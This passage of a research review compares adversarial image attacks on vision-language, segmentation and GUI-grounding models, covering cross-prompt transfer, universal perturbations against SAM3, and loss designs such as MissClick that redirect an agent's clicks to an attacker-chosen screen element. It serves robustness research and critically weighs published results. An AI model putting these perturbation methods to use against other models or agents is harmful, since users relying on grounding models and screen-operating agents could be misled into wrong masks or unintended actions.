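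Optimising the perturbations for 50 images took more than six hours on a graphics card with 48 GB of memory, or about seven minutes per image. Mittal and colleagues then found two ways to improve transfer across prompts, both of which act on the image. One uses the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to make a picture of the target text, then starts the attack from a perturbation that makes the photograph's features resemble the picture's. This raised average success on BLIP-2 from 80% to 92%, but the comparison is doubtful because the reported CroPA and plain-attack rates for two of the target texts are identical for BLIP-2 and Flamingo.

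The other improvement adds a loss that pulls the image encoder's attention features towards those of the generated picture. It raised the success rate from 84% to 97% for the target "bomb" on BLIP-2. Neither improvement carries over directly to an attack meant to produce an empty mask, because an empty mask has no corresponding picture to imitate.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens*, propose a rival method that leaves the text embedding unchanged. BLIP-2 processes a sequence of 32 visual tokens representing the image, then the prompt tokens, then the answer. They noticed that when a photograph of a cat was altered to make the model answer "dog", it was still represented mostly as a cat at positions other than the answer. Their contextual injection attack changes the image so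 that the model predicts the target word at all positions, with weights of 0.36 for the visual tokens, 0.24 for the prompt and 0.40 for the answer. Over 21 target words on BLIP-2, they report 83.5% success, compared with 67.5% for CroPA and 47.1% for the plain multi-prompt attack. Injecting the word only at the visual positions gave 48.7%, and only at the prompt positions 44.7%, so nearly all of the gain over the plain attack required both.

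Mittal and colleagues found the opposite order. The clearest conflict concerns the word "bomb" on BLIP-2:

| Study | Contextual injection | CroPA |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 93.6% | 70.7% |
| Mittal and colleagues | 42.0% | 84.3% |

Different rules for counting a success might explain part of this. Mittal and colleagues require exactly the target text, while Yang and colleagues show "A dog in this image" as a successful answer for the target "dog". Contextual injection pushes the model towards such full sentences, which an exact match would reject. But a more lenient rule should have helped CroPA too, and CroPA did worse in Yang and colleagues' tests. Each method did worse when tested by researchers proposing a different one, so the ranking remains open. The question matters less for segmentation, because a model that outputs a mask has no next-word predictions where an attacker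 could inject a target.

### Perturbed text in segmentation

Chen and colleagues found that perturbing the text during optimisation improved on the multi-text attack by about 2 percentage points on EVF-SAM, 5 to 6 on DMMI and 8 to 9 on EVF-SAM2. In their experiment with four image budgets, the gain grew with the budget, as we would expect from the small model. It was 1.7 points at 4/255, 3.0 at 8/255, 3.5 at 12/255 and 6.4 at 16/255.

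They then varied the settings one at a time. The rates below are in percent. The experiments appear to use RefCOCO, because the rates at the default settings match the main RefCOCO results.

| Setting | EVF-SAM | EVF-SAM2 | DMMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-text attack, text not perturbed | 81.7 | 26.4 | 66.0 |
| Default: update every 10 steps, text step 0.01 | 84.1 | 34.6 | 71.0 |
| Update at every step | 78.6 | 32.4 | 68.9 |
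| Update every 20 steps | 82.0 | 32.8 | 70.1 |
| Text step of 0.04 | 80.6 | 32.0 | 69.1 |
| Perturb only the query's own embedding | 80.6 | 27.1 | – |

On EVF-SAM, updating the text at every step or using a text step size of 0.04 makes the attack worse than leaving the text unchanged, apparently because the image is then optimised against a text that changes too fast or too far. On the other two models, the attack keeps part of its gain under both settings. The best text step size, 0.01, was also the smallest that Chen and colleagues tried, so a smaller one might do better.

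The last row matters most for this section's question. The perturbation can be applied in several places in EVF-SAM and EVF-SAM2, and Chen and colleagues tried three. When they perturbed only the query's own embedding, attack success fell by about 1 point on EVF-SAM and rose by less than 1 point on EVF-SAM2, where the average overlap with the true mask didn't improve. The gains on these two models came from perturbing the other two places.

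On EVF-SAM, perturbing the multimodal encoder's summary vector worked best. This vector also carries information from the image, so perturbing it simulates more than a change of wording. On EVF-SAM2, perturbing both of the encoder's inputs, the query's embedding and the image, worked best, and perturbing the summary vector came second, at 31.4%. When both inputs are perturbed, the adversarial image has to work even if the encoder receives a slightly different version of it, which resembles the ordinary practice of optimising an attack over small variations of the image.

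Chen and colleagues say the best place to perturb differs between the two models because the models fuse text and image differently. They used the best place for each model in their main comparison, apparently after trying all three on the same test data, so the reported gains are somewhat inflated. They did not compare the three places on DMMI, where the perturbation presumably acts on the text embedding, as their algorithm describes.

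### Ten iterations, or more?

The schedule of text updates gives a stronger reason to doubt that Chen and colleagues ran only ten iterations per image. Within a step, their algorithm updates the image first and then the text. If it updates the text every ten steps and the steps are numbered from 1 to 10, the only text update comes after the last image update and can't affect the image, so the method would be identical to the multi-text attack. If the steps are numbered from 0 to 9, the text changes once, by 0.01, near the start of the run. Intervals of 10, 15 and 20 steps would then all give the same result.

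The reported rates for those three intervals on EVF-SAM are 84.0%, 82.5% and 82.0%. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain these differences, because the default setting appears in two separate experiments and its rates differ by no more than 0.07 points on any of the three models. So the actual runs must have been longer than ten steps. Perhaps "ten iterations" refers to ten updates of the text, which would mean about a hundred image steps at the default interval. Even then, steps of 0.01 would move an embedding by at most 0.1, half of its 0.2 budget. Using the full budget would take twenty updates, or two hundred image steps.

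The size of the gain is also uncertain, because Chen and colleagues state that the compared attacks used the same proxy texts but do not say whether they ran for the same number of steps. If the multi-text attack ran for fewer steps, part of its deficit comes from the shorter run.

### More texts or a perturbed text?

The rates on RefCOCO allow a rough division of the credit. The middle columns give percentage points:

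| Model | Gain from using several texts | Further gain from the perturbation | Perturbation's share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVF-SAM | 45.1 | 2.3 | 5% |
| EVF-SAM2 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 44% |
| DMMI | 22.9 | 5.1 | 18% |

The shares differ so much mainly because the multi-text attack leaves little room for improvement on EVF-SAM and a lot on EVF-SAM2. The effect is more even as a share of the queries on which the multi-text attack fails. With the perturbation, the attack succeeds on 13% of these queries for EVF-SAM, 11% for EVF-SAM2 and 15% for DMMI. Across all three datasets, the range is 8% to 17%.

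Optimising over several texts may help partly because they cover more objects. This can't explain the gain from perturbing the text, because the perturbed attack uses the same texts as the multi-text attack.

The gains from adding texts and from perturbing them partly overlap, so whichever method is added second looks less useful. In the CroPA experiments on Flamingo, going from one prompt to ten raised success by 40 points and perturbing a single prompt raised it by 22, but doing both raised it by 52 rather than 62. Chen and colleagues measured the perturbation only after adding the extra texts. Testing a single-text attack with a perturbed embedding would show how much the perturbation helps on its own, and whether it helps with reworded queries for the covered object, queries for other objects, or both.

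It is also unclear whether the text perturbation has to be the worst case. Random shifts of the same size would need less computation, and if they worked equally well, the gain would come from variety and not from the min-max step. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report that comparison. For now, the 5 to 6 points on DMMI are the only clear gain in segmentation that seems to come from perturbing the text.

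## Can one perturbation work on every image as well as every query?

A single perturbation can remove most of SAM3's masks on images and queries that the attacker never used, but the published tests don't include long relational queries. The attacks in the last two sections optimised a new perturbation for every photograph, whereas a universal perturbation is optimised only once. *Vanish into Thin Air* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presented a universal attack on SAM2, which takes no text. Three universal attacks on SAM3 followed between August and November 2026.

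To compute a universal perturbation for a model that takes text, the attacker collects a set T of training pairs, each an image x with a query q, and looks for

min over δ of (1/|T|) · Σ L( f(x + δ, q) ), with |δ| ≤ ε and the sum over all pairs in T

The same δ has to work for the desk photograph and for a street scene. A pattern that hides the red cup at one particular spot does nothing to a bus at another, so the optimisation favours a δ that disrupts grounding wherever the object is and whatever it looks like. Such a δ probably also depends less on the exact query. A universal perturbation might therefore transfer to new queries more easily than one made for a single image, even though it has to work on more images.

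### How SAM3 answers a noun phrase

Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe a model that looks at the image before it considers the text. An image encoder turns the picture into features, and a separate text encoder processes the phrase. Six fusion layers then mix the phrase into the image features. From the result, a decoder fills 200 slots with candidates, each with a box, a mask and a score for how well it matches the phrase. The decoder also produces the presence score p, the probability that the concept is in the image at all, which multiplies each candidate's own score s_i to give its final score:

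c_i = p · s_i

Suppose the query for the desk photograph is "cup". The red cup's candidate has a score of 0.90 and the presence score is 0.95, so the final score is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86. With the usual threshold of 0.5, SAM3 keeps the mask. If an attack lowers the presence score to 0.50, the final score falls to 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 and SAM3 drops the mask. SAM3 also drops the white cup and every other candidate, because no candidate's own score can exceed 1, so no final score can exceed 0.50.

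An attack can also lower both scores moderately. Lowering only the presence score to 0.70 leaves the red cup's combined score at 0.63, and lowering only the candidate's score to 0.70 leaves it at 0.67. Lowering both to 0.70 gives 0.49, which is just low enough to remove the mask.

Carion and colleagues separated the scores because recognising a concept takes context from the whole image, while locating it is a local task. They train the candidate scores only on phrases that apply to the image, so SAM3 relies on the presence score to reject "giraffe" for the desk photograph.

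The design also limits where an image perturbation can act. EVF-SAM gives each query its own route from the pixels to the mask, but SAM3 has a single route for all of them. In condensed form,

answer = D( E(x), T(q) )

where E is the image encoder, T is the text encoder and D covers the fusion layers and everything after them. T(q) doesn't depend on the image, so all the damage has to pass through E(x), which is identical for every phrase. As with EVF-SAM, though, shared features don't guarantee transfer.

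### Universal Concept Disruption

Wang and colleagues published Universal Concept Disruption (UCD) in August 2026. Its 100 training images, each with up to four noun phrases, come from LVIS, a dataset with more than a thousand object categories, and from SACo-Silver, part of the benchmark released with SAM3. The optimisation starts from a random pattern, makes two updates per image and goes through the training set once, with a budget of 8/255. Its loss has four terms:

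| Term | Weight | Change that the term rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 1 | Image features move away from those of the clean image |
| Score | 0.5 | The ten best candidates get lower final scores |
| Area | 0.15 | The three best candidates get smaller masks |
| Dice | 0.5 | Those masks overlap less with the masks from the clean image |

Dice measures overlap, as IoU does, and equals twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The feature term acts on features that SAM3 uses for every phrase. The score term acts on the product of the candidate and presence scores, so it can lower either. The area and Dice terms matter for candidates that stay above the threshold, because their masks may still be too small or in the wrong place.

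Wang and colleagues measure the damage mainly by mask average precision (AP). To compute it, they rank the predicted masks by score and, at each correct mask, take the fraction of masks up to that point that are correct. Suppose SAM3 returns the red cup, then the laptop by mistake, then the white cup. The precision is 1/1 at the red cup and 2/3 at the white cup, so the AP is their average, about 0.83. If an attack removes the white cup's mask, that cup contributes zero and the AP falls to 0.5. Wang and colleagues use the COCO version, which averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so it also penalises imprecise outlines.

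On five datasets, with test images that they had not used in the optimisation, mask AP in percent fell as follows:

| Dataset | Clean | Under UCD | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACo-Gold | 65.68 | 18.69 | 72% |
| LVIS | 64.00 | 30.51 | 52% |
| RefCOCO | 57.30 | 13.77 | 76% |
| PhraseCut | 34.34 | 9.44 | 73% |
| OpenImages | 75.85 | 21.23 | 72% |
| Average | 59.43 | 18.73 | 68% |

The perturbation is least effective on LVIS, which supplied some of the training phrases. It removes the largest share of the score on RefCOCO, whose expressions weren't used in training. This suggests that the perturbation doesn't depend heavily on the training phrases. Wang and colleagues also report a measure that multiplies mask quality by how reliably SAM3 decides whether a concept is present, including for phrases that don't apply to the image. Its average over SACo-Gold and LVIS fell from 50.32 to 20.49.

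The effect depends strongly on the perturbation budget. Average mask AP was 56.73 at 4/255, hardly below the clean score, but fell to 5.81 at 16/255. Like the image-specific attacks on DMMI, a universal perturbation apparently has to reach a certain strength before it has much effect.

### What carries the attack over to new phrases

Wang and colleagues changed one part of UCD at a time and measured average mask AP over the same five datasets. The last column gives each variant's reduction as a share of the full attack's 40.70-point reduction.

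| Variant | Mask AP | Share of full reduction |
|---|---|---|
| One phrase per image | 46.00 | 33% |
| Two phrases per image | 37.15 | 55% |
| Three phrases per image | 24.91 | 85% |
| Four phrases per image (full attack) | 18.73 | 100% |
| Four phrases, shuffled between images | 27.71 | 78% |
| 4 × 4 grid of points instead of text | 27.94 | 77% |
| 8 × 8 grid of points instead of text | 26.42 | 81% |
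| Score term uses candidate scores only | 37.45 | 54% |
| Score term uses the presence score only | 57.34 | 5% |

More phrases per image clearly help. The first four rows are closer to a comparison of 100 training pairs with 400 than of one wording with four, because 100 images supply up to 100 different phrases even with one phrase per image.

The number of updates may differ too. Wang and colleagues specify two updates per image, but they describe the shuffling as if each image-phrase pair were a separate training item. If the optimisation also treated them separately, using four phrases gave four times as many updates as using one, and some of the gain came from longer training.

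The shuffled variant, which assigns the same phrases to the wrong images, is more informative. For example, "giraffe" might be paired with a picture of a kitchen. SAM3 should already give such a phrase a low presence score and return few masks or none, so the score, area and Dice terms can contribute little. The perturbation still achieved 78% of the full reduction. Common phrases such as "person" will sometimes fit their new image by chance, but most of the effect evidently doesn't require the phrase to match the image.

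Training with points instead of text was about as effective as shuffling, even though every test used text. On EVF-SAM, however, perturbations computed with points almost never worked on text queries. One likely reason for the difference is the single route through SAM3's image encoder. Another is UCD's feature term, which the attacks on EVF-SAM lacked. Wang and colleagues found that removing this term weakened UCD more than removing any other term. This fits the results for shuffled phrases and points.

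The row for the presence score is surprising. A presence score below 0.5 removes every mask, so an attack that lowered only this score could in principle erase everything. Mask AP fell by just two points, which means that the perturbation rarely pushed the presence score that low on test images. When the loss contains the product, its gradient has a part for each score:

∇(p · s) = p · ∇s + s · ∇p

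The optimisation can then lower whichever score gives way more easily on a given image.

It is unclear whether the presence-only run kept the feature term. If it did, it should have performed about as well as the shuffled variant, where the feature term produced most of the effect. The presence-only run's mask AP of 57.34 suggests that Wang and colleagues left the term out. If so, the run differs from the full attack in more than its score target, and it shows that the presence score is a poor target by itself but not how much that score adds to the full attack.

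### AdvPCS and the hardest phrase

*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (September 2026) presents AdvPCS, an attack optimised against text, points and boxes together. Its developers first ran three older attacks on SAM3 and saw that segmentation quality fell along with the model's confidence that the object was there. AdvPCS therefore targets that confidence directly. Unlike UCD, it has no term for the image features.

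For each training frame, AdvPCS prepares several versions of every prompt:

- A language model rewrites the noun phrase into others with a similar meaning.
- The candidate points lie to the left of the object's centre, at the centre and to the right of it.
- The candidate boxes are the tight box around the object and copies enlarged by 15% and 30%.

The attack keeps the text, point and box with the highest detection scores, because the perturbation currently suppresses these least. If "red cup" scores 0.10, "red mug" 0.35 and "red drinking cup" 0.60, the next update uses "red drinking cup".

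Optimizing the perturbation against the hardest phrase on a short list uses the same min-max idea as perturbing the text embedding, except that a user could actually type every phrase on the list. The phrases all mean roughly the same thing, so this step helps the perturbation work across rewordings, while its ability to work on new objects has to come from the other training frames.

The loss works on logits, the unbounded numbers that a model converts into probabilities: a probability p has the logit log(p / (1 − p)). For the presence score, which the paper calls global, the loss is the average over the training frames of

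(r_text − τ)² + (r_point − τ)² + (r_box − τ)²

Each r is the presence logit under one type of prompt, and τ = log(0.01 / 0.99), about −4.6, corresponds to a probability of 1%. A term contributes about 57 at a presence score of 0.95 and still contributes 21 at 0.50, where all the masks have already disappeared. Like the loss used on EVF-SAM, this one leaves a margin for unseen prompts.

A second loss does the same for the candidates' own scores, which the paper calls local, and gives boxes five times the weight because they proved the hardest to attack. A consistency term adds the average squared difference between the candidate probabilities under the three prompt types. This penalizes a perturbation that works against two types but not the third. For example, probabilities of 0.05 for text, 0.05 for points and 0.60 for boxes add 0.20 to the loss. The term falls to zero once all three probabilities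 reach the 1% target, so it has an effect only before then.

For video, AdvPCS adds terms that make SAM3's memory of the object change differently from frame to frame in the attacked video than in the clean one. These terms are meant to make an error in one frame spread to later ones. UCD has no such terms, but when Wang and colleagues used it to perturb only the first of 15 frames, mask AP on the remaining clean frames still fell by 4 points.

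The developers computed the perturbation on SA-Co, the dataset released with SAM3, with a budget of 10/255. SAM3's mean IoU in percent, before and after the attack, was:

| Prompt | Test dataset | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | SA-Co | 87.54 → 0.07 | 68.48 → 0.00 |
| Point | YouTube-VOS | 74.17 → 0.09 | 85.29 → 6.29 |
| Point | MOSE | 78.90 → 0.84 | 69.12 → 8.17 |
| Point | DAVIS | 68.21 → 0.32 | 69.73 → 7.89 |
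| Box | YouTube-VOS | 88.19 → 4.18 | 88.28 → 39.62 |
| Box | MOSE | 86.54 → 7.95 | 75.15 → 25.20 |
| Box | DAVIS | 87.98 → 3.95 | 88.14 → 41.13 |

The text results are the most extreme but the least informative about new data, because the only text test uses the dataset on which the perturbation was optimised. The training and test frames each come from a random sample of 100 videos, and the paper doesn't say whether the samples overlap. If they do, some of the near-total failure with text prompts may have occurred on images used to compute the perturbation. The point and box results don't have this problem because they come from datasets that weren't used in the optimisation.

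But the presence score can't easily explain those results. Carion and colleagues set it to 1 when a user clicks on or draws a box around a single object, because the user has already shown that the object is there. If the AdvPCS tests ran SAM3 in this way, the masks must have failed for other reasons, such as damaged image features. Losses on the scores can cause such damage without a separate feature term, because their gradients also reach the pixels through the image encoder. AdvPCS also has far more updates in which to find a perturbation that does this. It makes 22,500 (15 passes over 1,500 frames, with one frame per update), compared with a few hundred for UCD.

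Boxes resist the attack better than points, perhaps because they give more information about the object's location. Additional points also help SAM3, whose mean IoU under attack on DAVIS videos rose from 7.89 with one point to 22.85 with five. A more specific text query might help in the same way, but the developers varied only the number of points. They did find that AdvPCS remained strong on five selected groups of text prompts and was weaker when it didn't select the hardest prompt.

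### An attack computed without any text

*Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (Shen, Liu and Ding, November 2026) describes AUV, an attack that doesn't need text. It targets models that receive a prompt on the first frame of a video and then follow the object from memory. One loss pushes the memory of the first frame towards what the model would store if the object's mask were empty. Another flattens the features of later frames so that no location stands out. The default version uses masks on YouTube-VOS training videos as prompts during optimisation, with a perturbation budget of 10/255.

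Shen and colleagues also tested AUV on still images from RefCOCO, with the dataset's human-written expressions as queries. SAM3's mean IoU fell from 60.9% to 12.2%, and the share of expressions whose mask had an IoU above 0.5 fell from 67.3% to 12.1%. On the YouTube videos in SAM3's own benchmark, with noun phrases as queries, a score that combines mask quality with presence decisions fell from 50.2 to 0.3. Perturbations computed with points or boxes also transferred to text, though those computed with masks worked best.

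Their explanation is that the model's memory of an object is nearly the same whichever prompt introduced it. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for features that point in the same direction. Between mask, point and box prompts, the similarity was 0.98 to 1.00 for memory features but 0.61 to 0.86 for the decoder features that produce the mask. An attack on the memory should therefore work for all three types of prompt.

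This doesn't explain the RefCOCO result. Shen and colleagues didn't include text in the comparison, and a single photograph has no earlier frames to store in memory. More likely, the attack damages the image encoder's features before they reach the memory. SAM3 uses those features both to build its memory and to answer text queries. That would agree with the UCD results for shuffled phrases and points.

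Additional points weaken AdvPCS but not AUV. Under AUV, the average overlap on DAVIS was 7.1% with one point and 6.8% with sixteen. More points therefore don't help SAM3 recover from every universal attack.

### Queries far from the training phrases

RefCOCO provides the best evidence on queries unlike those used to optimise the perturbation. UCD optimised with noun phrases and AUV used no text, yet SAM3 lost 76% of its mask AP on RefCOCO under UCD and 80% of its mean IoU under AUV. The measures and budgets differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the attacks, but they show that an attacker can disrupt most referring expressions in RefCOCO without optimising on any of them. AdvPCS adds little evidence on this question because its text tests use only noun phrases from SA-Co.

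Including text in the optimisation helps but is not essential. In UCD, optimising with text prompts left mask AP 8 to 9 points lower than optimising with point prompts. AUV worked without text, but it used a larger budget and ten passes over a training set of more than 3,000 videos. More images may partly make up for the missing text.

These attacks look stronger than the image-specific ones on EVF-SAM and EVF-SAM2, even though they aren't tailored to a particular image or query. But the comparison is unreliable because the models and measures differ, and none of the three papers tests Chen and colleagues' attack on SAM3. SAM3's single image route and hard threshold may make it an easier target.

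RefCOCO is also a limited test of transfer between dissimilar queries. Its expressions are short, and "giraffe on left" still contains the noun phrase "giraffe". If a perturbation stops SAM3 from recognising giraffes, it defeats the longer query too, even if it doesn't affect how the model handles "on left". PhraseCut, the dataset of short phrases in the UCD tests, includes some relations between objects, but Wang and colleagues give only one score for all its phrases. None of the three papers reports separate results for relational and plain queries, or any results on the longer expressions of RefCOCOg.

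Such a test is difficult with SAM3. Carion and colleagues state that the model handles one or two attributes at most and doesn't support referring expressions. It still succeeds on about two thirds of RefCOCO without an attack, presumably because many of the expressions are close to noun phrases. It may fail on "the cup that the woman nearest the window is holding" even when the image is clean. A fair test would keep only the long queries that SAM3 answers correctly before the attack and report the results by query length and type of relation.

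In practice, a long query may be rephrased before it reaches SAM3. Carion and colleagues combine SAM3 with a multimodal language model that turns the request into noun phrases, inspects the masks SAM3 returns and tries other phrases until the result is satisfactory. For the woman's cup, it might try "cup", then "mug", then "white cup". It then matters less how far the user's sentence is from the training phrases, but the attack has to suppress every phrase the language model tries. If the attack suppressed 80% of phrases, and its success on each phrase were independent of the others, it would block all three attempts in only 51% of cases. Its results on phrases for the same object are probably correlated, so the true figure could be much closer to 80%. None of the three papers tests its perturbation against such a system.

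## Can an attack ignore the query, or send every query to one chosen place?

An attack that ignores the query can still make a grounding model miss most of the objects it would otherwise find, but the attacker can't choose what the model marks instead. To send the model to a chosen place, the attacker has to optimise the image for that answer, and the published attacks on grounding models do this with one known query at a time. Nobody has measured whether that image still redirects a grounding model when the query changes. The nearest evidence comes from agents that operate websites and computers.

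### Boxes and clicks written as digits

Unlike the segmentation models, MiniGPT-v2 and many models that click on screenshots write their answer as text, one token at a time. For the click (412, 530), a model with one token per digit writes 4, then 1, then 2, and so on. Each digit depends on the image, the query and everything the model has written so far.

To attack such a model, the attacker picks a reference answer with tokens y₁, y₂, … and computes

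L = − Σ log p( y_j | y₁ … y_{j−1}, x + δ, q ), with the sum over all tokens j

The loss is low when the model is likely to write the reference answer. The attacker either raises the loss for the correct box or lowers it for a chosen one. For example, if the answer contains the number 412 and the model gives its three digits probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, those digits add 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.69 = 1.02 to the loss.

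While computing the loss, the attacker feeds the model the earlier digits of the reference answer, even where the model would have written different ones. This method, called teacher forcing, avoids the step of picking a digit, which has no useful gradient. In the test, the model continues from its own digits, so one early mistake can cause errors in the later ones.

The loss also treats digits as unrelated symbols. Pushing the probability of the 2 in 412 close to zero raises the loss steeply, even if the model then writes 413 and the click barely moves.

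### Damaging the image features without a query

Gao and colleagues compared this kind of attack on MiniGPT-v2 with one that uses no query at all. The query-free attack looks for

max over δ of ‖ E(x + δ) − E(x) ‖², with |δ| ≤ ε

where E is the image encoder. It pushes the features of the altered image as far as possible from those of the original. With δ at zero the distance and its gradient are both zero, so an attacker has to start from a small random perturbation.

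Both attacks ran for 100 steps with a budget of 16/255. Without an attack, MiniGPT-v2 returned a box with an IoU above 0.5 for 81.2% of expressions, averaged over the eight validation and test sets of the RefCOCO datasets. The query-free attack cut this to 23.2%. For the attack on the text of the correct box, Gao and colleagues give an average of 33.9%, but their eight individual results average 38.9%, so the lower figure is probably an error. The query-free attack was stronger on all eight sets.

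The optimisation uses no query, so every test query is held out. The 23.2% is therefore a result about unseen queries, although Gao and colleagues don't present it as one. The attack affects all of them because the encoder processes the image before the language model combines it with the text, so the model uses the same damaged features to locate "the red cup" and "the laptop".

Some queries still work after such an attack. MiniGPT-v2 kept more than a quarter of its accuracy, and the point-based attacks on EVF-SAM left most text queries working, although they altered features that every query shares. The distance in the formula rewards any change to the features, including changes to the background that matter little for finding a cup. The feature term in UCD, an attack on SAM3, also targets features that every query shares, and it too rewards changes that may matter little for a given query.

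A query-free attack also doesn't let the attacker choose the outcome, such as sending the box to the laptop or hiding the red cup while leaving the white one findable. This hardly matters to the owner of a private photograph, but it makes the attack of little use to a seller who wants clicks on one product.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the query-free attack does better because it disrupts the visual features directly, while the other attack mainly disrupts how the model writes its answer. A poor loss for the box text would explain the result equally well, and the later work on screenshots supports that explanation.

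### One box for every query, or swapped boxes

Gao and colleagues also tried the two ways of steering boxes described in the first section, with a fixed corner box that covered 4% of the image. The table shows how often MiniGPT-v2 returned the box the attacker wanted, in percent:

| Goal | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed box for every query | 0.13 | 61.84 |
| Boxes swapped between objects | 8.89 | 30.14 |

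A fixed answer should also transfer to new queries more easily than a swap. Suppose a model chooses between the red cup and the white cup by the sign of

score = b + t · w

where b and w come from the image and t comes from the query. A positive score means the red cup. On the clean photograph, b is 0 and w is 3. "The red cup" has t = 1 and scores 3, and "the white cup" has t = −1 and scores −3, so the model gets both right.

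The attacker can send every query to the red cup by changing b to 1 and w to 0. The score is then 1 for any query, however it is worded. The attacker can swap the cups by making w negative, but must also keep b close to zero. Suppose the attack reaches w = −1 and b = 0.4. The two original queries now score −0.6 and 1.4, so both get the wrong cup. But a vaguer description of the red cup, with t = 0.3, scores 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the model still marks the red cup and the swap fails for that query.

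A fixed answer can therefore be made independent of the query, but a swap can't. But an attacker won't necessarily find the solution with w = 0. Leaving w at 3 and raising b to 3.5 also sends both original queries to the red cup, yet a more emphatic query for the white cup, with t = −1.5, scores −1 and still selects the white cup. Optimizing the attack on only one query doesn't favor either solution.

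The MiniGPT-v2 results fit this argument but don't test it. Gao and colleagues write each loss for a single query and don't report testing the box attacks on expressions left out of the optimisation. If they computed a new perturbation for every expression, the swap attack only had to move one query's box onto a neighbouring object, without distinguishing between queries. In that case, the gap between 61.84% and 30.14% must have another cause. Gao and colleagues point to the difference in targets, since the corner box is larger and always in the same place, while the swapped boxes vary in size and position.

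### From photographs to screenshots

A wrong answer about a screenshot can lead directly to an action. *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks* applies the same two ideas to SeeClick, OS-Atlas and UGround, three models that find buttons and fields from an instruction. It tests them on ScreenSpot-v2, which has 1,272 tasks on phones, desktops and websites.

The query-free attack again pushed the encoder's features away from the original. The targeted attack aimed for the top left 0.04% of the screen, which on a 1920 by 1080 display is about 38 by 22 pixels, a hundredth of the area that Gao and colleagues used. Both attacks had 100 steps and a budget of 16/255. "Low" resolution means about 200,000 pixels in total, as in a 448 by 448 image. All figures are percentages:

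| Model | Resolution | Accuracy without an attack | Share of accuracy lost to the query-free attack | Clicks sent to the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeClick | Low | 52.1 | 72.7 | 76.3 |
| OS-Atlas | Low | 44.9 | 63.4 | 3.7 |
| OS-Atlas | High | 82.3 | 59.0 | 0.4 |
| UGround | Low | 70.2 | 70.9 | 23.3 |
| UGround | High | 86.8 | 41.3 | 9.9 |

The query-free attack did serious damage to all three models, but sending every query to one chosen place worked well only on SeeClick, which builds on an older language model than the other two. The researchers suggest that OS-Atlas is hard to steer because it outputs a box rather than a point, so the attack has to get four numbers right instead of two.

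### Weighting digits by their place

In MissClick, Ran and Zhao replace the loss on the answer text with losses based on what happens to the click, using a different loss for each goal.

To push the click away from the right element, they compute a "soft" coordinate. At each digit position, the model's probabilities for 0 to 9 give an expected digit, and the expected digits combine according to their place:

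soft coordinate = 100 · E[d₁] + 10 · E[d₂] + E[d₃]

The attack maximises the squared distance between the soft click and the centre of the correct element. Changing a coordinate from 412 to 912 therefore increases the objective far more than changing it to 413, which has almost no effect.

The soft coordinate is a poor guide for aiming, however. In Ran and Zhao's example, the attacker wants the hundreds digit to be 5, and the model gives 1 a probability of 0.48, 8 a probability of 0.16 and 9 a probability of 0.36. The expected digit is

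1 × 0.48 + 8 × 0.16 + 9 × 0.36 = 5

which looks perfect, but the model will write 1, its most probable digit. The click lands some 400 units away, on a screen 1,000 units wide.

For redirection, Ran and Zhao therefore raise the probability of each target digit and weight its loss by 100, 10 or 1. Suppose the target is 520. In one case, the model gives the three target digits probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, and in another 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. An unweighted average of the digit losses is 0.61 in both cases. With the weights, the first case has

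(100 × 1.61 + 10 × 0.11 + 1 × 0.11) / 111 = 1.46

and the second has a loss of only 0.12. The optimisation concentrates on the hundreds digit until that digit is nearly certain.

Ran and Zhao tested only tasks that the model solves on the clean screenshot. For redirection, they picked another marked element on the same screen at random, and half of these targets cover less than 0.8% of the screen. With 100 steps and a budget of 16/255, the success rates in percent were:

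| Goal | Attack | OS-Atlas | UGround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click misses the right element | Query-free, image features | 58.5 | 42.2 |
| | Loss on the whole answer text | 37.9 | 27.1 |
| | MissClick, soft coordinate | 75.1 | 72.9 |
| Click lands on the chosen element | Loss on the whole answer text | 13.1 | 15.6 |
| | Loss on the digits, equal weights | 35.2 | 50.7 |
| | MissClick, digits weighted by place | 44.9 | 62.7 |

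The query-free rates almost match the 59.0% and 41.3% from the 2025 study at high resolution, so that attack's strength on these two models looks well established. The attack that uses a loss on the answer text is weaker than the query-free attack, as it was on MiniGPT-v2. But the soft-coordinate attack beats both, with the same query and model access as the answer-text attack. Using the query therefore doesn't inherently make an attack weaker, and the ranking Gao and colleagues found probably reflects their loss.

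Most of the gain in redirection comes from dropping the other tokens of the answer from the loss. This raises success by 22 points on OS-Atlas and 35 on UGround, and the place weights add another 10 and 12 points, respectively. OS-Atlas repeats the instruction in its answer before it writes the box, and those words probably dilute a loss averaged over every token.

Under teacher forcing, where the earlier target digits are supplied, OS-Atlas's most probable hundreds digit matched the target 96% of the time. When OS-Atlas wrote its own answer, it produced that digit only 58% of the time. For UGround, which writes two numbers rather than four, the figures are 90% and 77%. This supports the idea that boxes are harder to steer than points, since a longer answer has more chances to depart from the target. Distance also matters. For the quarter of targets farthest from the correct element, redirection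 succeeded 32% of the time on OS-Atlas and 52% on UGround.

### One altered screenshot, several instructions

Neither screenshot study tests whether a perturbation computed with one instruction works with another. MissClick optimises each perturbation for one screenshot and one instruction and tests it on that same pair, so its 75% and 63% results are for an attacker who knows exactly what the user will type. The targeted attack in the 2025 study also uses a single instruction in its loss.

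For an attacker who doesn't know the instruction in advance, the query-free attack may still be the better choice, because its success rates already apply to unseen instructions. To match them on new instructions, MissClick would have to keep 78% of its success rate on OS-Atlas and 58% on UGround. It isn't safe to assume it would, since single-text attacks on segmentation models often fell well short of attacks that used several texts.

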